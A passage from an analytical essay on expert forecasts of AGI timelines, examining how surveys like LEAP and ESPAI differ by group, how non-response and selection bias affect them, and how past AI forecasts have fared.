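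For AGI, the institute asked for a probability rather than a share of votes, which is an improvement. Its heading for the result, "Most experts expect 'AGI' before 2100", still doesn't mention the vote, though the text below it describes the question correctly.

### Industry staff, academics and superforecasters

If working for an AI company makes people expect faster progress, LEAP's industry members should forecast more progress than its computer scientists and economists, about two-thirds of whom are professors. Using the first three waves, Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of expert groups on each forecast where a higher or lower number clearly means more AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference.

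They call this similar to what chance would produce. With the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce about 20, so 32 is a little high. But the same people forecast the same quantity for several years, so one fluke can show up in many comparisons.

The groups are also small enough that a test could miss a moderate difference between them. On self-driving taxis in 2030, the median expert forecast 20% of US ride-hailing trips and the median member of the public 12%. If you picked one expert and one member of the public at random, the expert would give the higher figure about 63% of the time. With two groups of 76 people, a standard test would detect a gap of that size about four times in five, but it would usually miss one half as large. So industry staff and academics on the panel probably differ less than experts and the public do on taxis, but they could still differ somewhat.

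"Industry" is also a broad category. Only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If those 20 expected AGI much earlier than everyone else, the combined industry results could easily fail to show it. The institute's post on the eighth wave doesn't break down the AGI dates by occupation, so the groups' dates can't be compared directly.

The chief executives' dates are decades earlier than the panel's, while LEAP's industry members look much like its academics on most questions. So working in the industry doesn't seem to be enough to produce a forecast like Hassabis's. Leading a frontier company might be enough, whether because of what its leaders know, what they have to sell, or who ends up in the job.

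Superforecasters were also close to the experts. In the first three waves, their forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' in 69% of cases. They predicted less progress than the experts in 26% and more in 4%. By spring 2026, superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on some questions. They gave an earlier date for AGI, and they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public 2037.

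LEAP keeps the same members, so it can also measure changes of opinion more cleanly than a survey with a new sample each year. In both the first and eighth waves, members forecast how much AI will have changed society by 2040 on writer Nate Silver's ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, which closed roughly half the gap between the two groups.

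The superforecasters may have changed their forecasts because they saw the same new models as the experts. But LEAP's members can also compare their forecasts with everyone else's after the institute publishes each wave. By the eighth wave, the two groups had had many chances to see each other's forecasts, so their matching answers of 80% are not independent evidence.

The groups can also agree and still be wrong. In the fourth wave, the median expert forecast that the top score on a hard coding benchmark in 2026 would be 14%, but a model scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

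The wide disagreements in LEAP are between individuals, and knowing which group an expert belongs to helps very little in predicting which side they will take. A quarter of experts thought that drugs discovered with AI would earn at least half of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, and another quarter thought the share would be 10% or less. One expert wrote that there was a wide consensus about the rapid evolution of AI, while another wrote, "Rapid progress scenario is unhinged." On questions that let experts give a range, disagreement between them accounted for 51% of the total variation and each expert's own uncertainty for 49%.

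### Economists and AI staff on the same scenarios

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) put similar questions to a different set of people: 69 economists, 27 staff of AI companies, 25 AI policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. The researchers recruited economists from lists of authors, conference speakers and leading departments. They also made a separate attempt to recruit famous economists, but only two ended up in the sample. They drew the company staff at random from research and engineering teams at firms behind leading models and at well-funded startups.

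Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the economy overall and under each scenario. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. This scenario is closer to HLMI than to LEAP's AGI, which leaves out physical work. Here too, respondents were predicting which scenario a panel of experts would choose as the best match.

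| Group | Slow, average | Moderate, average | Rapid, average | Rapid, middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | 7–20% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% | 5–15% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% | 5–25% |

Karger and colleagues combine company staff and policy professionals into one group of "AI experts". The middle half of that group gave the rapid scenario a 5% to 20% chance, almost the same range as the economists. This goes against the common idea that economists are more sceptical than people in AI, at least about how fast the technology will improve.

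Most of the disagreement is again within the groups. For the rapid scenario, the highest and lowest group averages differ by 5.5 percentage points, while the middle half of economists' answers spans 13 points. For the slow scenario, a quarter of economists said 17% or less and another quarter said 60% or more.

The groups differ more clearly on what rapid AI progress would do. If it happens, the median economist expects the US economy to grow by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, the median superforecaster 4.0% and the median AI expert 5.3%. But the median economist's range, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, is 1% to 7%, which easily includes the AI experts' figure.

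The study is not an independent check on LEAP, because the same institute helped run both and they used similar scenarios and recruitment. LEAP's members gave the rapid scenario higher probabilities in February 2026 than this study's respondents did over the preceding months. Karger and colleagues take this as early evidence that people were coming to expect faster progress.

### What the variance decomposition measures

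Karger and colleagues also examined why economists' forecasts differ. In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham had argued that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve, rather than about economics. To test this, the researchers split the variance of the forecasts (their average squared distance from the mean) by cause.

Suppose one economist expects growth of 2% in 2030 and another expects 3%, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Their average is 2.5%, and each is half a point away from it, so their disagreement adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the variance of the combined forecast. Their own uncertainty adds 1.4² = 1.96. Disagreement therefore makes up only 11% of the total variance of 2.21, even though the two forecasts are a full point apart.

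The researchers fitted a probability curve to each economist's forecasts, then split the variance a second time, into variance within scenarios and variance between them. For simplicity, they merged the slow and moderate scenarios.

| Source of variance among economists | GDP growth, 2030 | Share of adults in the labor force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
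| Disagreement between economists within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about the scenario | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance comes from uncertainty, and the rest from disagreement. Nearly all of the disagreement is among economists who assume the same scenario for AI progress but expect different economic outcomes. Karger and colleagues conclude, contrary to Cunningham, that the main dispute is about what capable AI would do to the economy.

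Economists clearly disagree about AI progress, since their probabilities for the slow scenario range widely. The 0.3% is tiny because the scenario makes little difference to their growth forecasts. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 5% chance and another gives it 30%. If both expect growth of 3.3% with rapid progress and about 2.3% without it, their overall forecasts for 2030 differ by only a quarter of a point, compared with a total standard deviation of 1.5 points. The same two economists could be decades apart on when AGI will arrive. The decomposition is good evidence about disputes over GDP and jobs, but it gives no reason to think that disputes over AGI dates are small.

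The table compares individual economists with each other, so it doesn't measure the gap between professions either. The finding that groups differ less than their members do comes from comparing the groups' answers. The method also required the researchers to discard 11% to 21% of economists' forecasts, depending on the question, because in those cases the overall forecast contradicted the one for rapid progress.

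Each scenario combines software, research, creative work and robotics, so two economists who both assume rapid progress may picture different machines. Some of their apparent disagreement about economics could therefore be disagreement about AI. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because respondents who departed from the scenarios as written mostly did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. In that future, LEAP's AGI would arrive well before HLMI.

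## Who is asked and who answers

A researcher's opinion reaches readers only if the researcher went into AI, was invited to give an opinion and replied, and someone then reported the answer. People who expect AGI soon may be more likely to pass some of these four filters than people who expect it late or never. If so, the published dates will be earlier than informed people as a whole expect, even if everyone answers honestly. Researchers have studied who replies more than the other filters, though mostly to defend survey answers about the risks of AI rather than its timing.

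### Who goes into AI

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* attributes a person's view of timelines partly to knowledge of AI and partly to unrelated factors, such as an optimistic temperament or a particular reading of the history of technology. People who start out optimistic about AI are more likely to make a career of it, so AI researchers should give earlier dates than equally well-informed people who chose other work. The effect should be stronger for AGI researchers. It applies only to forecasts that rest on personal judgement, but most AGI forecasts do.

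Suppose 100 people know the same amount about AI, and their dates for AGI average 2060. The ten most optimistic, who average 2035, become AI researchers. The other 90 average about 2063. Of the 28-year gap between the two groups, 25 years come from the researchers being earlier than the overall average and three from the others being later. For this reason, AI Impacts thinks most of the bias is in the small group that joined the field.

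AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* uses a collection of public predictions compiled for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It converts each prediction to the first year in which the person who made it seemed to think human-level AI more likely than not.

| Who made the prediction | Predictions since 2000 | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
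| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

AI Impacts concludes that the bias could be as large as two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else. It admits that expertise could explain the gaps instead, since AGI researchers may know something the others don't.

The second gap is doubtful for another reason. The 2101 figure comes from six people, and other evidence contradicts it. AI Impacts itself mentions a survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in which computer scientists and other academics gave similar answers. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) describes a survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh in which two groups of AI and robotics experts gave median dates of 2061 and 2065. The non-experts in that survey gave 2039, more than 20 years earlier, though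 they were hardly typical of the public, since they were readers of an article about a program that had beaten professional poker players. Optimists may therefore be more likely to go into AI, but it's unclear whether AI researchers end up more optimistic than outsiders.

### Which researchers get an invitation

The gap between AGI specialists and other AI researchers has better support. In the summer of 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues approached random attendees at two mainstream conferences, ICML for machine learning and IJCAI for AI in general, and at a joint conference on human-level AI in Prague that included the annual AGI conference. The 164 people who completed the survey estimated when AI would be able to match a typical human at various shares of the tasks people are paid to do. The median estimate was a 50% chance that, within 50 years, a single system would be able to do so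 for 99% of those tasks.

The team then compared the conferences, allowing for respondents' jobs, regions and gender. If it used natural logarithms, its results imply that attendees in Prague gave times about 46% as long as the others did for that 99% system. If someone at ICML said 50 years, a similar person in Prague would have said 23. For a much easier milestone, separate systems that can together do half of all tasks, the Prague times were 69% as long, and the difference was not quite statistically significant at the 5% threshold.

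Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that the Prague attendees were less uncertain, because fewer years separated their 10% and 90% dates. But a narrower range follows almost automatically from earlier dates, since someone who halves the time until each of their three dates also halves the gaps between them. For the 99% system, the range shrank by almost exactly the same proportion as the time until the dates, so relative to how far off they thought the system was, the Prague attendees were about as uncertain as everyone else.

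Conference, job, region and gender together explained only about 8% of the variation in dates for that system, so the conference someone attended is a poor guide to that person's forecast. The choice of conference matters more for a survey's average, which can move by decades if the organisers invite mostly AGI specialists. Choosing between mainstream venues seems to matter far less, judging by those AI Impacts added in 2023.

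Early surveys relied heavily on AGI specialists. About 80% of the surveys that AI Impacts had recorded targeted AI or AGI researchers, and around half of those targeted AGI researchers, who were a small part of the field. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, attendees of AGI conferences made up 20% of the people invited. They also replied much more readily than the others:

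| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| Most-cited authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 |

As a result, 42% of the answers came from the AGI conferences, which helps explain why the survey's overall median matched the median for those conferences. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences in the first two rows, and they think this partly explains the higher response rates there.

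### Where researchers took their first degree

A survey's forecast also depends on where the invited researchers studied. In the 2016 ESPAI survey, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America gave it the same chance within 74 years. For the two countries with the most respondents, the figures were 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. The same survey would have produced a date of 2044 if it had included only graduates of Chinese universities, and 2092 if it had included only graduates of American ones. The published date of 2061 combines both groups' answers with those of researchers who studied elsewhere.

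*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* shows that the gap remains after adjusting for gender, citations, seniority and the wording of the question, with the North Americans' times to HLMI still nearly three times as long as the Asians'. The gap varied by milestone, from less than half a year for truck drivers to about ten years for surgeons and shop staff and 64 years for the full automation of labor. Europeans, not Asians, gave the earliest date of the three groups for automating AI researchers. The groups agreed most closely on the nearest and most concrete milestone, where they presumably had the most shared evidence.

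The pattern continued in 2022 and 2023. In 2023, people with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. The 44-year gap from 2016 isn't directly comparable, because it is between Asia and North America alone, not between Asia and all other regions combined.

Nobody has established the cause. Many of the Asian respondents in 2016 were studying or working outside Asia, probably with the same software and papers as their colleagues, so current access to information is an unlikely explanation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues instead grouped people by where they lived and found the reverse: residents of Asia gave longer times than residents of North America for the 99% system. Their sample was small, and the reversal may be due to chance. Still, forecasts that depend so much on where people were undergraduates can't be based only on technical knowledge.

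### How many people reply

AI Impacts reports a 15% response rate for its 2023 survey, excluding email addresses that didn't work. It puts the UCL survey's response rate at 4%, well below the 7.6% that UCL reports. To make the rates comparable, the table divides every count by the number of emails sent.

| | ESPAI, 2023 | UCL, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 (16%) | 7,595 (8%) |
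| Finished it | 2,650 (13%) | 5,318 (5%) |
| Counted as respondents | 2,778 (14%) | 4,260 (4%) |

AI Impacts got two to just over three times the response rate of O'Donovan and colleagues, depending on the measure, but it also did more to encourage replies. Sandkühler and colleagues announced the AI Impacts survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. They also offered $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another, each with 5% of the addresses. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so they extended the offer to everyone. O'Donovan and colleagues paid nothing and sent two reminders. They assume that their respondents are to some extent self-selected.

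Neither rate is unusual. Sandkühler and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people is only about 10%. A low response rate biases the results only if the people who reply differ in opinion from those who don't. If people ignore the email because they are busy, and busy people hold the same views as everyone else, a 4% response rate does not bias the average.

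To look for it, AI Impacts used public information to compare 369 people who replied in 2023 with 589 who didn't.

| Group | How often they replied, compared with others | Difference in HLMI dates |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in industry | 61% | None reported |
| Women | 66% | None reported |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% | None reported |
| People with undergraduate study in Asia | 84% | 11 years earlier |

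All four groups are under-represented, though the comparison differs slightly from row to row. Women expected less extreme outcomes from HLMI, good or bad, but they were about one in ten of those invited, which limits how much their absence could change any average. The biggest shortfall is among industry researchers. AI Impacts doesn't mention it in the FAQ defending the survey, though it matters to anyone who thinks people in companies know more.

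Established researchers were also less likely to reply in 2016. On average, the people who replied had 39% fewer citations than those who didn't, and had spent 8.6 years in the field rather than 11.1. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* calls these differences small, which understates them. But they probably had little effect on the forecast dates, because neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected HLMI.

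### Critics, and the difference between risks and dates

The best-known complaint about ESPAI is that people worried about AI are more willing to respond. A commenter on the forum post *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* compared relying on researchers who work on long-term AI to polling specialists in the philosophy of religion and concluding that most philosophers believe in God. The commenter suspected that the AI Impacts survey had a weaker version of the same problem, because its response rate was about 17%. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

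Katja Grace answers such critics in AI Impacts' FAQ. Her main replies are:

- The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk.
- About 95% of the people who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so few can have left in protest at the questions about extinction.
- Only 10.3% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so committed worriers can't have been a large share.
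- People who had thought about those impacts only a little, or very little, gave human extinction or a similar disaster a median chance of 5%, the same as respondents as a whole.

The last reply is the strongest, because someone who has barely thought about a subject is unlikely to spend fifteen minutes on a survey to promote a view of it. Grace makes a good case that enthusiasts didn't produce the 5% figure.

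Her replies are a weaker defense of the dates. The FAQ gives no matching comparison of HLMI dates between people who had thought a lot about the subject and people who hadn't. The invitation was too vague to reveal the questions about extinction, but "the future of AI progress" is a fair description of the questions about timing, so a researcher who thinks that forecasting AI is a waste of time could have deleted the email without opening the survey.

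The low drop-out rate for the 2023 survey leaves out 492 people who opened it and answered nothing. Only 73% of respondents finished the 2022 survey, so the low rate in 2023 is not a defense of the 2022 results.

Some people refuse to answer because of their views. When Müller and Bostrom sent out their questionnaire, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." They then picked 28 people who hadn't answered and pressed them by personal email. Three answered. The two from the most-cited group expected human-level AI earlier than that group's average. The third, from the philosophy conference, gave a date earlier than that group's mean but much later than its median. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expect later dates, but three answers are weak evidence, and the views of the 25 who still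 refused matter most to this question.

AI Impacts tried something similar in 2024 by giving people a link to explain why they weren't taking part. Of the 12 who used it, two mentioned fears about the effects of such research, for example that it would encourage efforts to slow AI down. Grace guesses from this that opinion might explain at most 10% of refusals, and says the effect on the results would be small.

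That claim can be checked for the dates. In 2023, 15,681 people with working addresses didn't reply. Suppose that 10% of them didn't reply because of their views, that all of these expected HLMI later than the median respondent, and that the other non-respondents thought like the people who replied. That 10% would be 8.5% of everyone invited, and the true median would be at about the 55th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received, instead of the 50th. The date would be somewhat later, but this wouldn't overturn the survey. The conclusion would be very different if opinion explained half of all refusals, a possibility that evidence from 12 people can't rule out.

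A better test, which Grace herself suggests, would be to offer a random group of researchers far more than $50 to reply. If many more of them replied and the dates stayed the same, non-response could hardly be distorting the forecast.

### What a slight preference for replying does

People often assume that a survey with thousands of answers must be accurate. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018), the statistician Xiao-Li Meng gave a formula for how wrong a large sample can be when it isn't random:

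error in the average = r × √((1 − f) / f) × s

Here f is the share of the invited people who replied, and s is the standard deviation of opinion among everyone invited. The crucial term, r, is the correlation between a person's opinion and whether that person replied, and it is zero when the two are unrelated. The number of replies affects the error only through f, so inviting ten times as many people and getting ten times as many replies does not change the error.

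ESPAI had 2,778 replies from about 20,000 people, so f is 0.139. If the correlation is 0.05, which most researchers would call negligible, the error is 0.05 × √(0.861 / 0.139), or about 0.125 standard deviations. A random sample of n people has a typical error of 1/√n standard deviations. The two errors are equal when n = 1/0.125², or about 64. The 2,778 replies would therefore estimate the average opinion about as accurately as 64 replies from people chosen at random.

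A small difference in response rates is enough to produce a correlation of 0.05. It would arise if exactly half of the 20,000 expected HLMI by 2047 and 15.6% of that half replied, compared with 12.2% of the other half. Among the people who replied, 56% would then expect HLMI by 2047, when the true figure is 50%. The usual margin of error for 2,778 random replies is about two percentage points either way, so the survey would seem to have ruled out the true figure.

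The real correlation for ESPAI is unknown because nobody knows what the people who didn't reply think. If it were 0.01, the replies would be as informative as about 1,600 random ones, but if it were 0.1, they would be as informative as only 16.

Using the formula to rank the surveys at a single correlation can mislead, because the correlation tends to shrink when fewer people reply. At a correlation of 0.05, UCL's 4,260 replies from 99,516 people would be worth only about 18 random ones, far fewer than the smaller ESPAI sample would be worth. But if people with one opinion were 28% more likely to reply than people with the other in both surveys, as in the example above, both would be off by the same six percentage points. UCL's low response rate therefore counts against it only if the lack of payment and reminders left it with a more opinionated set of respondents. That is plausible, but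 no one has measured it.

Even 64 randomly chosen conference authors would be a useful sample of the field, and much better than a few famous experts. But the narrow band that AI Impacts draws around its average curve accounts only for random variation, so it makes the average look more certain than it is.

### Correcting for who is missing

When organisers know how a group of respondents differs from the people invited, they can partly correct for it by reweighting. Each reply counts for as many invited people as it has to represent. Suppose a team invites 1,000 authors and asks whether they expect HLMI by 2040:

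| | Invited | Replied | "Yes" among those who replied | "Yes" among those who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 700 | 140 | 40% | 40% |
| Industry researchers | 300 | 30 | 60% | 30% |

Of the 170 people who replied, 74 (44%) said yes. Industry researchers made up 30% of the people invited but only 18% of those who replied, so the team counted each academic's reply as five people and each industry reply as ten. Since 40% of the academics and 60% of the industry researchers who replied said yes, the weighted share is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 60% = 46%.

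The team can't see the last column. In this example, the industry researchers who replied were unusually optimistic, and only 33% of all 300 would have said yes, so the true figure for the 1,000 authors is 38%. Reweighting moved the estimate further from the truth because it gave more influence to 30 people who didn't represent their colleagues. The method corrects for differences between groups in how often they reply. The critics of ESPAI have in mind differences of opinion within a group between those who reply and those who don't, which reweighting can't correct.

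The published date of 2047 comes from an unweighted average of respondents' curves, but it can be roughly corrected for region. About 39% of the 2023 respondents with a known region had taken their first degree in Asia. If such people replied at 84% of the average rate, they made up about 46% of those invited. They expect HLMI 11 years earlier, so raising their share by seven percentage points moves the combined date about 0.8 years earlier, to 2046. The best-documented non-response bias in the survey therefore makes its date slightly too late, whereas critics suspect that such bias makes it too early. The effect is much smaller than the 17 years that the wording of the question can add.

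A similar correction for employer would need an HLMI date for each sector, which AI Impacts hasn't published.

### Whose forecasts get repeated

Most people learn about AGI timelines from quotations rather than surveys. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, first posted in 2015, gives several reasons why predictions of early dates get more publicity. People tend to announce beliefs that they think others don't share, and "AGI is a long way off" used to sound too obvious to say. Someone who expects AGI within ten years also has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers have more reason to print it.

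The way people collect forecasts can add to the problem. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, a test of whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. The collection of predictions that AI Impacts used recorded the bet as a dated forecast from Kurzweil and recorded nothing from Kapor.

This can happen without anyone making a mistake. Suppose ten people each write a book about life in 2050. One expects AGI in 2035, the next in 2045, and so on, up to 2125. Their median date is 2080. But only the first two have any reason to put AGI in their books, so a reader of all ten books will find two forecasts, with a median of 2040.

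AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys and found that the statements' median dates were less than a decade earlier. It expects surveys to be less skewed toward surprising opinions, since respondents don't need one to take part, are usually anonymous and can answer in a few minutes. The estimate is old, and the statements that get the most attention have changed. Hassabis's latest date is about 18 years earlier than the conference authors' 2047, though he answered three years later and has information and incentives that they lack. O'Donovan and colleagues complain that "a few powerful voices" dominate the public debate about AI. A reader who knows only those voices is relying on perhaps a dozen people, chosen largely because what they say is striking.

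## How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

AI researchers have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and some of those dates have passed. Forecasts of smaller steps, such as a benchmark score or a company's revenue, can be checked every few months, and several teams have scored them. Forecasters mostly underestimated AI progress, and in mathematics they were off by decades. They correctly predicted that AI would have had little effect on economic growth or employment by now.

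### The 95 predictions and a spreadsheet error

For four years, people could cite Armstrong and Sotala (2012), *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, to argue that experts know no more than laypeople about AI timelines. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of those dates to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone gave a range.

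The predicted dates were often fifty years apart. Armstrong and Kaj Sotala counted 62 of the predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert, and the two sets looked almost the same. Experts placed AI 16 to 25 years away in 34% of their predictions, and non-experts did so in 39% of theirs. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and those looked similar too. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise adds nothing to such predictions, and the lack of feedback on AGI forecasts is a plausible reason.

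However, the data didn't record who was an expert. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column about how each person arrived at a date. The 62 "expert" predictions were those based on "expert authority", meaning an expert's unexplained intuition or a layperson's reliance on experts. An AI researcher who gave an argument was therefore counted as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the mistake and noted that Grace could find it only because the data were public.

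Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by what people did for a living:

| Group | AI 10–25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups do differ, although some are tiny. The table shows only how long each group expected to wait for AI, so it can't show which group's dates were more accurate. The correction removes the evidence that experts forecast no better than laypeople, but it doesn't provide evidence that they forecast better.

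The comparison with failed predictions is also weaker than it looks. A prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had already passed, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2060 could not be counted as a failure. The failed predictions will therefore skew toward short-range ones, regardless of the forecasters' skill.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the collection, which keeps 65 predictions after removing duplicates, survey medians and other doubtful entries. The data don't support the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, since age and predicted waiting time were almost uncorrelated (−0.017). Predictions from before and after 2000 put AI about equally far ahead. Most of the predictions were made within twenty years of each other, so this similarity is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it would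 be if the predictions had been spread over fifty years.

The pioneers made some very bad predictions. Among the seven AI researchers in the collection who gave dates before 2000, the median date was 1988. But these were public statements, which are biased towards exciting dates. When the computer scientist Donald Michie polled 63 people in the field in 1972, their median answer was fifty years, or 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that this was further in the future than the median in almost every later survey, and that almost three-quarters of the answers had not yet been proved wrong. Michie apparently offered only five options, so some people may have rounded up. Even so, his survey makes it hard to argue that AI researchers have always thought AGI was twenty years away.

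### Milestones from the 2016 survey

The first ESPAI asked about 32 narrower milestones as well as HLMI. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the respondents gave 20 of them a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years, so those dates have now come due. Some of the better-known milestones turned out as follows:

| Milestone | 50% date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds | 2019 | Late |
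| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 | Late |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | On time or early |
| Write simple, readable Python programs | 2024 | Early |
| Write a good high-school essay | 2026 | About four years early |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | About 2050 | More than 20 years early |

About half of a well-calibrated group's milestones should arrive before their 50% dates, so a mixture of early and late results is evidence that the researchers were well calibrated. Levermore (2023) graded the whole list and found the same pattern, with text generation and coding advancing faster than the researchers expected and games and robotics more slowly. He also compared the researchers' forecasts with a random assignment and took the result as slight evidence that they knew which areas would advance fastest. Alexander's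 *Through a Glass Darkly* opens with a joke that only the 352 experts who were asked had predicted the AI revolution.

Levermore had to judge for himself whether each milestone was feasible, because a milestone can be "feasible" even if nobody has built the system. In the discussion of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, he changed his mind about the computer game StarCraft after a reader provided sources.

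A commenter in the same discussion raised a more serious objection, pointing out that respondents to the 2022 survey still placed several milestones about five years away, including some that ChatGPT reached a few months later and at least one that AI had already reached. The commenter concluded that the 2016 group had been lucky. That may be too harsh, since one good survey and one bad one don't prove luck. But respondents who didn't know that AI had already reached a milestone were not forecasting it from inside knowledge, and published machine-learning researchers can easily be out of date on areas outside their own.

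The next batch of milestones looks likely to arrive earlier than forecast. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave at least a 50% chance that AI could build a payment-processing website by itself by 2028 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). By late 2026, AI agents were often finishing software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

### The mathematics nobody expected

The largest miss in the record comes from the 2024 ESPAI. In December 2024, the median researcher thought AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, until about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. AI solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026. In November,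 a proof produced with AI settled another, the Riemann hypothesis.

The forecast gave a 50% chance of success within 30 years, by 2054, but AI succeeded 28 years earlier, in September 2026. If the chance of success were the same every year, the forecast would imply only about a 4% chance of success by then. One solved problem could have been a fluke, but by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the error.

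Other forecasters did only a little better. Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help solve one, by 2040. Spread evenly over the years, that is about a 7% chance by September 2026, and the target is easier because helping counts. Benjamin Todd, a LEAP panellist, gave 7% by the end of 2027. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), the median among 17 forecasters was December 2035. This question is stricter because the AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof.

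In January 2025 Hassabis said that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". LEAP panellists who gave high odds often cited this as concrete evidence, while those who gave low odds generally left it out or dismissed it as corporate talk. Hassabis was wrong about who would solve it first, since the September solution came from OpenAI, but his date was off by only about two months.

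Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of progress whose timing nobody can predict. They distinguished progress by "grind", which takes effort and money and is fairly easy to schedule, from progress by "insight", which can come at any time. They guessed from the hypothesis's age that it "probably isn't right on the cusp of being solved". The guess was sensible and held for 14 years. The wide margins of error they recommended for insights would have helped the 2024 respondents.

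### Two early tournaments

Surveys take a few minutes, so respondents may not have tried hard. Forecasting tournaments are a fairer test because they pay participants for accuracy or select them for it.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict what the best scores on four AI benchmarks would be in the middle of each of the next four years. He reported the first results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022).

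| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool AI | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters didn't expect MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025. Their mistakes were mostly about language models, which were improving fastest. They were nearly right about video and slightly too optimistic about altered images.

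The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run from June to October 2022, was much larger, with 169 participants who were either superforecasters or specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants refined their forecasts over four stages, with prizes for good written explanations, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall.

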